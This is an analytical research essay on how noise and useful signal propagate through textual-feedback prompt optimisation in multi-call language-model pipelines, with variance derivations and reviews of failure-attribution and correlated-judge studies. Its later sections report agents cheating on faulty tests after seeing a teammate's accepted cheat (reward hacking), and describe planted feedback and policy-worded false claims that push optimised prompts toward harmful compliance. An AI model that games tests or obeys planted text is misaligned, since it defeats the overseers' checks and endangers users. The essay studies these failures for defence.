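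*BoostAPR* (2026), on training models to repair programs, is more relevant to the question of length. If a whole patch earns a single reward, the variance of the training signal grows in proportion to the patch's length in tokens. Giving credit only to the tokens that make real edits divides the variance by the ratio of all tokens to edited ones. If 20 of a patch's 100 tokens are edited, perfect allocation would reduce the variance fivefold.

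Another approach passes no criticism back. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message in a run with an alternative, rerun everything downstream, and compare the final scores. The noise in this comparison depends on how much the scores vary and how many reruns each message gets, but not on the number of agents. In six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, the measured noise variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value. Longer chains need more reruns, because each message needs its own. The method produces only a score for each message, whereas textual feedback can suggest what to change in the prompt.

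### What the proof takes for granted

Huang and colleagues state some of the proof's assumptions openly and leave others implicit.

| Assumption | Purpose in the argument | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise adds up linearly | Gives the sum N_{k−1} + δ_k | Yes |
| New noise is uncorrelated with old noise | Removes the middle term | Yes |
| Noise averages zero | Makes the mean square equal to the variance | Yes |
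| Stopping does not depend on the size of the noise | Separates the factor 1 − p from the noise | Yes |
| Stops at different hops are independent | Allows the factors of 1 − p to multiply | No |
| p is the same at every hop | Produces a geometric series | No |
| The signal stays constant | Turns a limit on noise into a floor under the SNR | No |

They defend linearity by comparing it to a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve with a straight line near one point. This works well for small changes, but rewriting a paragraph of criticism is not obviously a small change. They acknowledge that the sorting model reads the actual text, so its decision whether to stop can depend on the noise in a given case. But they argue that the decision depends on the type of error, and that type is unrelated to size over many inputs.

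Two of the assumptions can be relaxed. First, the noise can have a constant bias, because the bias levels off as well. When p = 0.2, an overshoot of 1 point per hop would settle at an average of 4 points instead of growing to 100 points after 100 hops. Second, the stop probability can vary from hop to hop, as long as it never falls below some positive minimum, which then replaces p in the limit. Some variation is likely, because Huang and colleagues found that the later calls in the HotpotQA pipeline sent most criticism upstream early in training and kept more of it local towards the end.

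The constant signal is harder to reconcile with the routing procedure. In the equation for N_k, noise starts to build up again on the hop after a stop, so some message must continue past the stop. The equation therefore describes a filter that removes the noise and lets the useful advice through, as happens when the sorting model splits a mixed fault correctly. But a STOP_GRADIENT blocks the whole message. If every stop worked that way, any message that reached a call k hops from the output would have met no stops on its way, and its noise would still have a variance of kσ².

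## What happens to the useful signal when feedback is blocked?

The limit in Proposition 4.2 applies only to noise, which is easy to limit on its own. If every call stopped all feedback, p would be 1 and no noise would travel upstream, but only the last call would receive feedback about a wrong answer. Whether a prompt improves depends on the SNR, so the effect of stops on the signal matters as much as their effect on the noise.

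### Blocking messages or filtering them

Suppose for the moment that stops fall at random and that each one removes a whole message. Criticism of the final output then reaches a call k hops away with probability (1 − p)^k, and its noise still has the full variance of kσ². Huang and colleagues do not work out the SNR for this case, but it follows from their equations. If a missing message counts as zero, the averages over all questions are

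mean square of the signal = (1 − p)^k × (mean square of S)

noise variance = (1 − p)^k × kσ²

The factor (1 − p)^k cancels when the signal is divided by the noise, so the SNR is the same as it would be without stops.

With p = 0.2, only about 1.2% of messages cross 20 hops. The average noise variance at that distance is 0.23σ², far below the limit of 4σ², but only because nearly all the messages are missing and count as zero. A developer would have to run about 87 questions for one message to reach a call 20 hops away, and TextResNet runs eight per step.

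A filter that removes noise piece by piece and leaves the signal at full strength works much better. Proposition 4.2 gives its noise variance. The table sets p to 0.2, and both the mean square of the signal and σ² to 1.

| Hops | SNR without stops | Share of whole messages that arrive | Their SNR | SNR with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
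| 20 | 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 5 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 |

### Keeping irrelevant messages away

Stops should not be random. If the sorting model identifies the faulty call, blocking whole messages has a benefit that the noise equation leaves out.

Suppose the extractor's keywords should become more specific by 2 points. The extractor is two hops from the output and each hop adds noise with a variance of 2.5, so each message that reaches it has a noise variance of 5. Suppose also that the extractor is at fault in two of eight questions, and that in the other six the answer generator misread good hints. If all eight messages reach the extractor, the average signal is 0.5, because six of them contain no signal for it. Averaging divides the noise variance by eight, to 0.625, so the SNR is 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4. If the sorting model blocks the six irrelevant messages, the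 average signal is 2 and the noise variance is 5 / 2 = 2.5, so the SNR is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6.

So correct stops quadruple the SNR, even though the two messages that arrive are as noisy as before. The gain depends on how many messages are irrelevant, not on the depth of the chain.

TextResNet's instructions mostly describe this kind of sorting. If a fault is purely local, blocking the feedback loses nothing useful, because the earlier calls had no errors to correct. If a fault is purely upstream, the sorting model rewrites the criticism before passing it on and may happen to improve it, but its instructions don't include removing noise.

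Only mixed faults require a filter, and Proposition 4.2 in effect assumes that the sorting model splits the criticism correctly every time. The model did so in the Chevrolet run, but its formatting rules could also lead it to block the whole message, including advice that an earlier call needed.

### When the stop is a mistake

The false-stop probability q is the chance that a hop blocks useful signal. If each hop lets the signal through with probability 1 − q, independently of the others, the mean square of the signal shrinks by a factor of (1 − q)^k after k hops. Dividing by the noise variance with stops gives

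SNR after k hops = (1 − q)^k × (mean square of S) / [σ² × ((1 − p)/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)]

The denominator levels off as the chain grows, but the numerator keeps shrinking. The table again sets the signal strength and σ² to 1.

| Hops | No stops | p = 0.2, q = 0 | p = 0.2, q = 2% | p = 0.2, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
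| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.000007 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.004 | almost 0 |

With a false-stop probability of 2%, stops more than triple the SNR at 20 hops. Their advantage is greatest at around 50 hops, where the SNR is about 4.5 times what it would be without them. Beyond about 190 hops, stops lower the SNR. With a false-stop probability of 10%, they lower it beyond about 10 hops.

The same crossover exists for any q above zero. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) eventually falls exponentially with imperfect stops, as it does in the information-loss model, but only as 1/k without stops.

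In the short pipelines that people build, stops can raise the SNR even if q is not tiny. With p = 0.2, they raise it at three hops (the distance to the HotpotQA question rewriter) if q is below about 13%, and at 20 hops if q is below about 8%.

False stops near the output are the most harmful. If the sorting model wrongly stops feedback at the answer generator, the feedback doesn't reach the hint generator, the extractor or the rewriter. The same mistake at the extractor affects only the rewriter.

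### Direct paths past the calls in between

The useful signal has to pass through every step unless it has another route. TextResNet adds direct paths that carry outputs forward, while LLM-AutoDiff adds direct paths that carry feedback backward.

TextResNet's shared record is a dictionary with separate entries for the rewritten question, the keywords, the passages and the hints. A later call can therefore read the question directly, without relying on the calls in between to repeat it. Huang and colleagues report that adding this record, without any sorting or stops, raised TextGrad's F1 on HotpotQA from 24.86 to 32.15.

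If every call had to read everything that was kept, the total number of tokens read would grow with the square of the chain's length. In a chain of 20 calls that each write 500 tokens, the calls would read 95,000 tokens in total, compared with 9,500 if each read only the previous call's output. TextResNet avoids this by giving each call only the dictionary entries on a fixed list. It also limits the longest entries, with at most 20 Wikipedia passages per search and 3,000 characters for the error trace of a failed program.

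Under these limits, a fact in the 21st passage is lost to every later call, which is the problem the dictionary was meant to solve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such simple limits are not enough in the worst case. The dictionary also cannot undo a false stop, because it does not store the criticism of the final answer.

A skip connection can get around a false stop. Yin and Wang borrow the idea from neural networks, where some connections bypass layers so that gradients do not fade. In LLM-AutoDiff, a skip connection sends feedback from a late part of the system directly to an early prompt, in addition to the usual route. In their example, an agent plans and carries out several actions, a final component combines the results, and the skip connection sends feedback from that component to the planner's task description.

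In the additive-noise model, feedback that crosses one hop instead of 20 has 20 times the SNR. But a direct path does not sort the feedback, so the early call also receives criticism of failures it did not cause. For the eight questions above, a direct path to the extractor would raise the SNR from 0.4 to 0.8, less than sorting would. Using both would raise it to 3.2.

Direct paths also add to the input of each critic and rewriting call. Criticism of a prompt now arrives by two routes, and a critic that skips the intermediate calls needs another explanation of how the early output affected the result. LLM-AutoDiff merges identical feedback, but it would presumably keep both copies of the same advice if they were worded differently. Developers also have to place the connections by hand, and Yin and Wang leave automatic placement to future work.

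### Removing the final answer from the feedback

An experiment with TEP shows that a pipeline can do badly when its calls get no guidance from the final result. TEP improves prompts in two phases. In the local phase, a critic at each call scores that call's output for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and refinement continues until the scores settle. In the task-level phase, TEP uses the correct final answers to make small edits to each prompt that serve the goal of the whole system.

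Chen and colleagues removed one phase at a time. Without the local phase, F1 on HotpotQA fell by 11.9 points. Without the task-level phase, it fell from 48.7 to 22.3, below the unoptimised pipeline's 33.9. They attribute this to each call reaching its own optimum, and these optima not combining into good answers. For example, a critic that rewards completeness could lead the hint generator to write long hints that bury the one fact the answer generator needs.

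This resembles a chain in which every call blocks all feedback. Local critics still make mistakes. Noise doesn't accumulate from call to call, but the results are still poor.

The purely local version probably made far fewer edits, which weakens the comparison. By default, TEP runs 20 rounds of the local phase and 40 of the task-level phase, and Chen and colleagues left the other settings unchanged. Fewer edits would explain a smaller improvement, but not a score below the unoptimised pipeline's. The low score is also hard to reconcile with TEP's rule of keeping only edits that do not lower performance on a validation set. Either the starting prompts were worse than those of the unoptimised pipeline, or the rule worked differently in the local phase.

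### How often does the sorting model get it right?

Huang and colleagues tested their sorting model by deliberately creating an upstream fault. They ran a batch of HotpotQA questions and shuffled the rewritten questions before passing them to the extractor, so each extractor call received a sensible question from a different example. When the feedback came back through the chain, the sorting model correctly traced the error to the answer generator's input in 96% of cases.

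At face value, this suggests a false-stop probability of at most about 4% at that call. If it were 4% at every call and p were 0.2, stops would raise the SNR for up to about 70 hops.

But a shuffled input is an easy case, because hints about a film director obviously lack the facts needed to identify a Chevrolet engine. The real Chevrolet failure was subtler, because the hints described an engine from the right company but the wrong family.

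The test also contains only upstream faults, so a model that always attributed the fault to the input would score 100%. The test therefore gives some evidence about q but none about p. To measure p, the researchers would have to plant local faults, for example by giving the answer generator good hints and a bad prompt, and count how often the sorting model stopped the feedback.

The labels from 50 HotpotQA trajectories are closer to normal use. About 85% of TextResNet's messages were clean, compared with 25% of TextGrad's. About 5% of TextResNet's messages were vague, 7% were instructions for a later call to fix an earlier call's mistake, and 3% attributed a later call's mistake to an earlier call.

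This is a large improvement, though it comes from the whole method and not from stops alone. It also gives little evidence about false stops, because annotators labelled the messages that TextResNet sent, and all three faults are problems with the advice a call receives. None of them covers an early call that should have received advice but got none.

### Finding the fault in real failures

Researchers call the problem of finding which agent and which step caused a failure "failure attribution." *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts marked the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automated method found the right agent in 53.5%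 of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

The experts found the task difficult too. They spent more than 84 hours on it between them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

More recent methods do better on the same logs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to check how each agent used the information it received. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A sorting model should treat this as a local fault and stop the feedback there. BLADE distinguishes such new errors from inherited ones, then rereads the whole log to choose the decisive step.

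*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures from much longer runs, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive error. Its labelling rule closely matches the choice TextResNet's sorting model has to make. The fault lies with an instruction if it already contains the error, and with the agent carrying it out only if that agent introduces the error. In one run, a trip-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the food budget but kept the wrong hotel total.

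The table shows how often the best method in each study found the exact step.

| Failed runs | Origin of the error | Average steps | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Natural | 8.7 | BLADE | 54.0% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One system | Natural | 51.6 | BLADE | 31.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One system | Planted | 7.5 (whole benchmark) | BLADE | 80.9% |
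| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | RCTA | 24.1% |

The table shows the result for RCTA, the LongRCA Bench team's own method, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best of the five earlier methods the team tested scored 13.2%. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, RCTA scored 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, so a stronger model helped only a little.

The newest comparison also shows modest progress. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces back the steps that contributed to it. With two models on both Who&When and LongRCA Bench, it beat the best of ten other methods by about 2 to 3 points while using 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The comparison did not include RCTA.

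Exact-step scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the right step is often debatable. When two people labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and the same agent role 66.1% of the time. But even for the role, RCTA was right in only 51.1% of runs, compared with 40.3% for always guessing the most common role for each type of task.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

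BLADE found the decisive step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with planted errors but only 31.0% of those with natural ones. Part of this gap is due to length, since the runs with planted errors are much shorter. Even among the runs with planted errors, accuracy fell from 78.8% for runs of four to seven agent steps to 56.1% for longer ones.

Planted errors can also leave traces unrelated to the mistake itself. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the creators of Who&When Pro inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier to pick out the faulty step. Although it scored each step without comparing it with the others, it found the planted error in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games and in 95% of runs in a second system. On the text-game runs, GPT-4.1 found 58.8%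 of the errors, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%.

The classifier did much worse on natural errors. On a benchmark with both planted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap, because all the coding failures in the benchmark were planted and most of the agent-task failures were natural.

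Training a model on planted errors does not solve the problem. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the text-game runs, and both found at least 99.7% of the errors. In those runs, the agent's written reasoning always or almost always stopped right after the planted error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. The same could happen to a sorting model trained on shuffled inputs.

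BLADE's check of whether an agent misused what it received is the closest equivalent to TextResNet's decision. In Magentic-One runs with planted errors, 59.5% of the agent decisions that failed this check were the decisive error. In the natural failures of Who&When, only 11.9% of the decisions that failed were the decisive error, compared with 5.2% of those that passed. Some of the other failed decisions were probably real mistakes that did not decide the outcome. But if every failed check triggered a stop, most stops in natural failures would happen at the wrong call.

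None of these benchmarks measures q directly. Of the runs with natural errors in the table above, those from the automatically generated systems in Who&When are closest in length to a pipeline of a few calls, so they allow a rough estimate. Suppose the fault lies four hops from the output, so a sorting model has to pass the criticism on four times and then stop it. If all five decisions are equally reliable and the feedback ends at the right call 54% of the time, each decision is right about 88% of the time, which makes q about 12%. With that q and p = 0.2, stops would raise the SNR for up to about four hops and lower it after that.

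TextResNet's sorting model may do better than this, because the criticism it receives draws on the correct answer, which BLADE did not have. It could also do worse, because it judges one call at a time without access to the whole run. Huang and colleagues' annotators could test which is true by labelling the stops as well as the messages.

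## When does the bound on noise fail?

Proposition 4.2 shows that the noise variance stays at or below 4σ² in a chain of any length when the stop probability p is 0.2. The proof assumes that errors at different hops are unrelated, that errors keep the same strength as they travel, and that every error has the same chance of being stopped. Huang and colleagues did not work out what happens without these assumptions, so the formulas below extend their model. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with p kept at 0.2.

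| Assumption changed | Noise variance after 20 hops | After 100 hops | Still bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95σ² | 4.0σ² | Yes |
| Errors at any two hops have a correlation of 0.5 | 18.9σ² | 20σ² | Yes |
| Each hop enlarges the existing noise by 20% | 84σ² | 7.4 million σ² | No |
| The filter never catches 10% of the noise | 5.6σ² | 13.6σ² | No |

### Errors that point the same way

Unrelated errors partly cancel, because an overshoot at one hop may meet an undershoot at the next. But if one language model writes the feedback at every hop, it may misunderstand the same point each time. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors at any two hops. A sum of k errors then contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) cross terms of ρσ², so the variance without stops is

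kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, this is 210σ² after 20 hops, compared with 20σ² for unrelated errors.

If each stop clears all the noise at once, a message in a long chain carries noise from four hops on average when p = 0.2. But the mean square of that number is 36, because a few messages cross many hops without a stop. The variance of unrelated errors grows with the number of hops, and the variance of identical errors grows with its square. The limit is a weighted average of the two:

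σ² × [(1 − ρ)(1 − p)/p + ρ(1 − p)(2 − p)/p²]

This gives 4σ² when ρ = 0, 20σ² when ρ = 0.5 and 36σ² when ρ = 1. The limit still doesn't depend on depth, but it may be too high to be useful. In the keyword example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the SNR in a long chain from 0.4 to 0.08. Twenty hops of uncorrelated errors with no stops would give the same SNR.

A filter that removes each piece of noise separately does better, with a limit of 11.1σ² at ρ = 0.5, because removing some of the related errors breaks up the long runs that add most of the noise.

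### How often do models make the same mistake?

Huang and colleagues did not measure ρ. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which several models judge the same items. These studies use a closely related formula, in which n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Differences in difficulty between items explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

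In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each was right in more than 90% of cases. These three models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

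| Judges | Average error correlation | Limit on noise if hops were equally correlated (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 4σ² |
| One leading model and one small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 6.2σ² |
| Ten judges from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10.7σ² |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 16.5σ² |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 21.9σ² |

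Using models from different companies therefore does little to make their errors independent. Pairing a strong model with a weak one helps more, but the weak model probably adds more noise at each hop, which raises σ².

Multiple-choice tests show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

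One result seems to point the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Whether this shows that their errors were unrelated depends on how often the models were wrong. Suppose overlap is the share of items that both judges got wrong, out of those that at least one got wrong. If each judge is wrong on 10% of items, unrelated errors would overlap by about 5%, and an overlap of 20% means a correlation of about 0.26. If each is wrong on a third of items, an overlap of 20% means no correlation.

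None of these figures can be used directly as ρ for feedback. The judges all examined the same item, whereas each hop deals with a different call, which probably makes errors less similar. But a single model usually writes all the feedback in a chain, which could make them more similar. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one small model with different random seeds, and the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

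### Errors that grow from hop to hop

A remark that the search keywords were perhaps too broad could turn into an instruction to search only for exact product names, so that the existing error grows as it is passed along. Chen and colleagues argue that a small misjudgement at a late call can compound as it moves upstream, but they do not measure by how much.

Suppose each hop multiplies the existing noise by a before adding its own. The equation for the noise becomes

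N_k = (1 − Z_k)(aN_{k−1} + δ_k)

and its variance is

V_k = (1 − p)(a²V_{k−1} + σ²)

Each hop multiplies the old variance by (1 − p)a². The variance settles only if this factor is below 1, which requires

p > 1 − 1/a²

If each hop enlarges the noise by 20% (a = 1.2), the variance stays bounded only if the stop probability p exceeds about 31%. With p = 0.2, a must be below about 1.12. The limit on the variance is already much higher near that threshold, reaching 25σ² at a = 1.1.

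The claim that any positive stop probability is enough to bound the noise holds only if noise does not grow relative to the signal. A model that exaggerates the true and false parts of a message equally does not lower the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

Chen and colleagues found that feedback in their coding pipeline grew 19% longer with each call, but that figure is not an estimate of *a*. Longer feedback may repeat old criticism or add correct detail, and neither makes existing errors larger.

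Some messages can still be useful when the average variance is unbounded. With p = 0.2, about 59% of messages in a long chain carry noise from at most three hops, whatever the value of a. The average grows without limit because of the few messages that cross many hops without a stop.

### The same threshold in Kalman filtering

Engineers encountered the same condition when they sent sensor readings over unreliable wireless links. A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, by predicting its next value and correcting the prediction with each new measurement. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) analyzes what happens when each measurement arrives only with probability λ.

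In the simplest case, the tracked quantity is multiplied by A at every step and receives a random disturbance of variance Q. If no measurement arrives, an error variance of P grows to A²P + Q. If one arrives, the variance drops below a fixed ceiling, however large it was before. Keeping only the steps without a measurement gives a lower bound S on the long-run average, where

S = (1 − λ)A²S + Q

This has a finite solution only if (1 − λ)A² is below 1, so the arrival rate λ must exceed 1 − 1/A². Sinopoli and colleagues proved that this condition is exact when tracking a single quantity. With A = −1.25, the critical rate is 36%. They simulated that system at arrival rates of 30% and 40%, and the estimation error grew dramatically at 30%.

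The threshold for feedback has the same form, with p in place of λ and a in place of A. In both problems, errors multiply between random interruptions, and the average error stays finite only if the interruptions come often enough.

In a system with several quantities, the fastest-growing one sets a minimum for the critical arrival rate. *A Characterization of the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, by Mo and Sinopoli, reports that the 2004 paper could not calculate the exact rate for every system. Park and Sahai later did so in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, and showed that when measurement times are randomly varied, the rate depends only on the fastest-growing quantity. For feedback, this suggests checking which kind of error grows fastest, since an average growth rate could hide one kind that never settles.

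A bounded average is also a stricter requirement than stable behaviour. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura proved in *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* that the filter's error variance settles into a stable distribution under a weaker form of boundedness. Similarly, most messages in the feedback model can stay fairly clean while the average noise grows without limit.

The parallel does not show that real feedback has such a threshold. An engineer can often calculate A from the physics of the system, but no one knows the value of a for feedback. A measurement also adds new information about the vehicle, while blocking feedback only removes text. Most importantly, a wireless link loses measurements regardless of how wrong the current estimate is, whereas a sorting model reads the criticism before deciding whether to block it and is likely to let through the errors that look right.

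### Errors that the filter never catches

Suppose a filter removes noise piece by piece, but a fraction f of the noise looks so much like good advice that the filter never catches it. That part accumulates as if there were no stops, while the rest levels off as before. In a long chain, the variance is about

fkσ² + (1 − f)σ²(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.2 and f = 10%, the variance after k hops is 0.1kσ² + 3.6σ². It grows slowly, and stops still help a great deal, reducing the variance after 100 hops from 100σ² to 13.6σ². But the variance has no upper limit, and the noise that reaches the early calls increasingly consists of plausible mistakes that the filter cannot catch. These mistakes make up 10% of the noise added at each hop, 36% of the variance after 20 hops and 74% after 100.

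Clearing all the noise at every stop would keep the variance bounded, because it would also remove the errors that nobody had noticed. But a language model can remove an unnoticed error only by discarding the whole message, including the useful signal.

Even errors that the filter sometimes catches can cause trouble. Suppose the filter has a 39% chance per hop of catching one half of the noise and a 1% chance of catching the other half. The average is 20%, but the limit is about 50σ², compared with 4σ² if the chance were 20% for all of the noise. Nearly all of the 50σ² comes from the half that is hard to catch.

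The proof of Proposition 4.2 assumes that the decision to stop depends on the type of error and not on its size. Under this assumption, each type has its own stop probability, and the bound fails if any type has a stop probability of zero.

### Why plausible mistakes get through

TextResNet makes such a type likely because it instructs the sorting model to find where the fault lies, but not to check whether the criticism from downstream is true. For example, advice to add model years to the search keywords could be useless, but a sorting model that follows its instructions would still send it to the extractor because it concerns keywords. Only the call that rewrites the prompt includes a warning that feedback may be noisy and an instruction to pick out what is correct.

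The sorting model also writes the message it sends upstream and reads that message at the next hop. In Huang and colleagues' default setup, GPT-4o-mini has to detect mistakes it has just made. By default, Chen and colleagues also use the same model for the critic and the call it criticises.

Models are worse at catching their own mistakes than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models a set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without saying which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis accounted for some models being more lenient and some answers being more convincing to all of them. Kim and colleagues found a related effect between models. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because their wrong answers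 counted as right whenever the key contained the same mistake.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that more checking does not remove errors the checker cannot see. A checker may miss errors because it shares the model's weaknesses. A strong model's mistakes are also subtle, so even an unrelated checker misses more of them. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes while a larger share of those mistakes gets past the checker, which would lower σ² but raise f.

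Checkers can also be right about most of the errors they report and still miss many others. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked their solutions almost every time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions still passed.

A model can still usefully check its own work if it has something new to work with. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefit to narrower questions, alternative answers to compare and evidence the first attempt missed. TextResNet's sorting model sees each call's prompt, input and output, so it can reject criticism that contradicts them, but they don't help it judge criticism that depends on a fact found in none of them.

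Using a different model might help too, but Huang and colleagues' results do not settle this. F1 on HotpotQA fell from 46.2 to 45.1 when they made Claude 3 Haiku the sorting model, but one model still handled every hop and had to catch its own mistakes.

The bound is most likely to fail because of uncaught errors, which require no unusual conditions, only a filter that always misses some kinds of mistake. Shared blind spots make these errors add up faster, since a model that cannot detect an error will probably repeat it. If the uncaught 10% of the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between hops, it contributes 21σ² after 20 hops instead of 2σ², and its contribution grows with the square of the depth.

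### Text that someone plants

Proposition 4.2 is about averages over random noise. Someone who deliberately plants text can choose wording that most filters let through. If each hop stops noise with probability p = 0.2, a random piece of noise has a 1.2% chance of surviving 20 hops. A message worded so that each hop passes it on 98% of the time has a 67% chance. If only 1% of the noise is of this kind, the average stop probability is still 19.8%, so a developer who measured p would not notice the problem. The attacker can also make the error as large as they like, whatever σ² is.

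Planted text can enter feedback through the inputs and outputs that TextResNet's sorting model reads, which may include web pages or error messages from programs. Huang and colleagues mention that such error messages could be "adversarially verbose", but treat this as a problem of length.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested what planted feedback does to TextGrad. They optimised a chatbot's prompt and measured the share of harmful requests the chatbot then carried out. Harmful requests in the training data did not raise this share in the default setup, but raised it by 16 to 18 percentage points with two other ways of scoring answers. Tampering with the feedback scores raised it by as much as 48 points. Fake feedback hidden in the requests raised it by 23 points in the default setup, and clearly marking off the suspect text cut that increase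 to 7 points. The system had only one prompt, so the experiment shows how much harm bad feedback can do to the prompt it reaches, but not how far it spreads through a chain.

### How faults spread between agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far an error spreads through ordinary messages between agents. They put a single false but plausible notice about a moved data source into one agent's instructions. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and a reviewer agent did not reliably stop it. In chains, the error moved along one agent at a time. In their fitted model, each agent has a 92% chance per round of picking up the error from its neighbour and a 0.5% chance of dropping it.

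Xie and colleagues also derive a threshold like the one for amplified noise. An error starts to spread if the chance of adopting it, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the chance of dropping it. This condition applies to networks in which messages can circulate. In a one-way chain, the connection measure is zero, so the condition is never met, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

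When Xie and colleagues planted false claims through ordinary inputs, the wording made a large difference. In the LangChain framework, a bluntly stated claim reached the final result in 0% to 3% of runs, depending on the task, while the same kind of claim worded like official policy reached it in 85% to 97%. A stop probability measured on the blunt version would be almost useless for predicting how often the official-sounding version is stopped. As a defence, the researchers added software that checks each claim against a record of confirmed facts and, where needed, outside evidence. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

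Catching an error may not be enough if other agents can still read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

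Vaid's experiments concerned cheating, not bad advice about a prompt, but they are relevant to how a stop works. In them, labeling a piece of work as rejected gave much weaker protection than never showing it. A STOP_GRADIENT keeps criticism from reaching earlier calls at all, whereas the call that rewrites a prompt receives advice meant for other calls and relies on an instruction to ignore it.

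## Do routed and local methods work better in deep pipelines?

Huang and colleagues tested TextResNet on four pipelines built by Wu and colleagues. One is the HotpotQA pipeline from the earlier sections. In BigCodeBench, three model calls write code, write tests for it, and revise the code after a program runs the tests. The PubMedQA pipeline answers yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. In STaRK-Prime, two calls score five candidate entries from a biomedical database, and the ranking earns 1 point if the right entry comes first, half a point if second, and so on.

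Almost all the calls used GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3 Haiku, two small models from 2024. Scores in the table are out of 100. The last row, from Chen and colleagues, is for TEP, the local method.

| Method | HotpotQA (F1) | BigCodeBench (tasks passed) | PubMedQA (accuracy) | STaRK-Prime (ranking score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 33.9 ± 0.8 | 34.2 ± 1.4 | 57.3 ± 1.1 | 39.8 ± 0.8 |
| DSPy | 44.9 ± 0.3 | 33.8 ± 2.8 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 41.4 ± 0.04 |
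| TextGrad | 24.9 ± 1.2 | 35.7 ± 0.1 | 57.0 ± 2.2 | 41.3 ± 1.7 |
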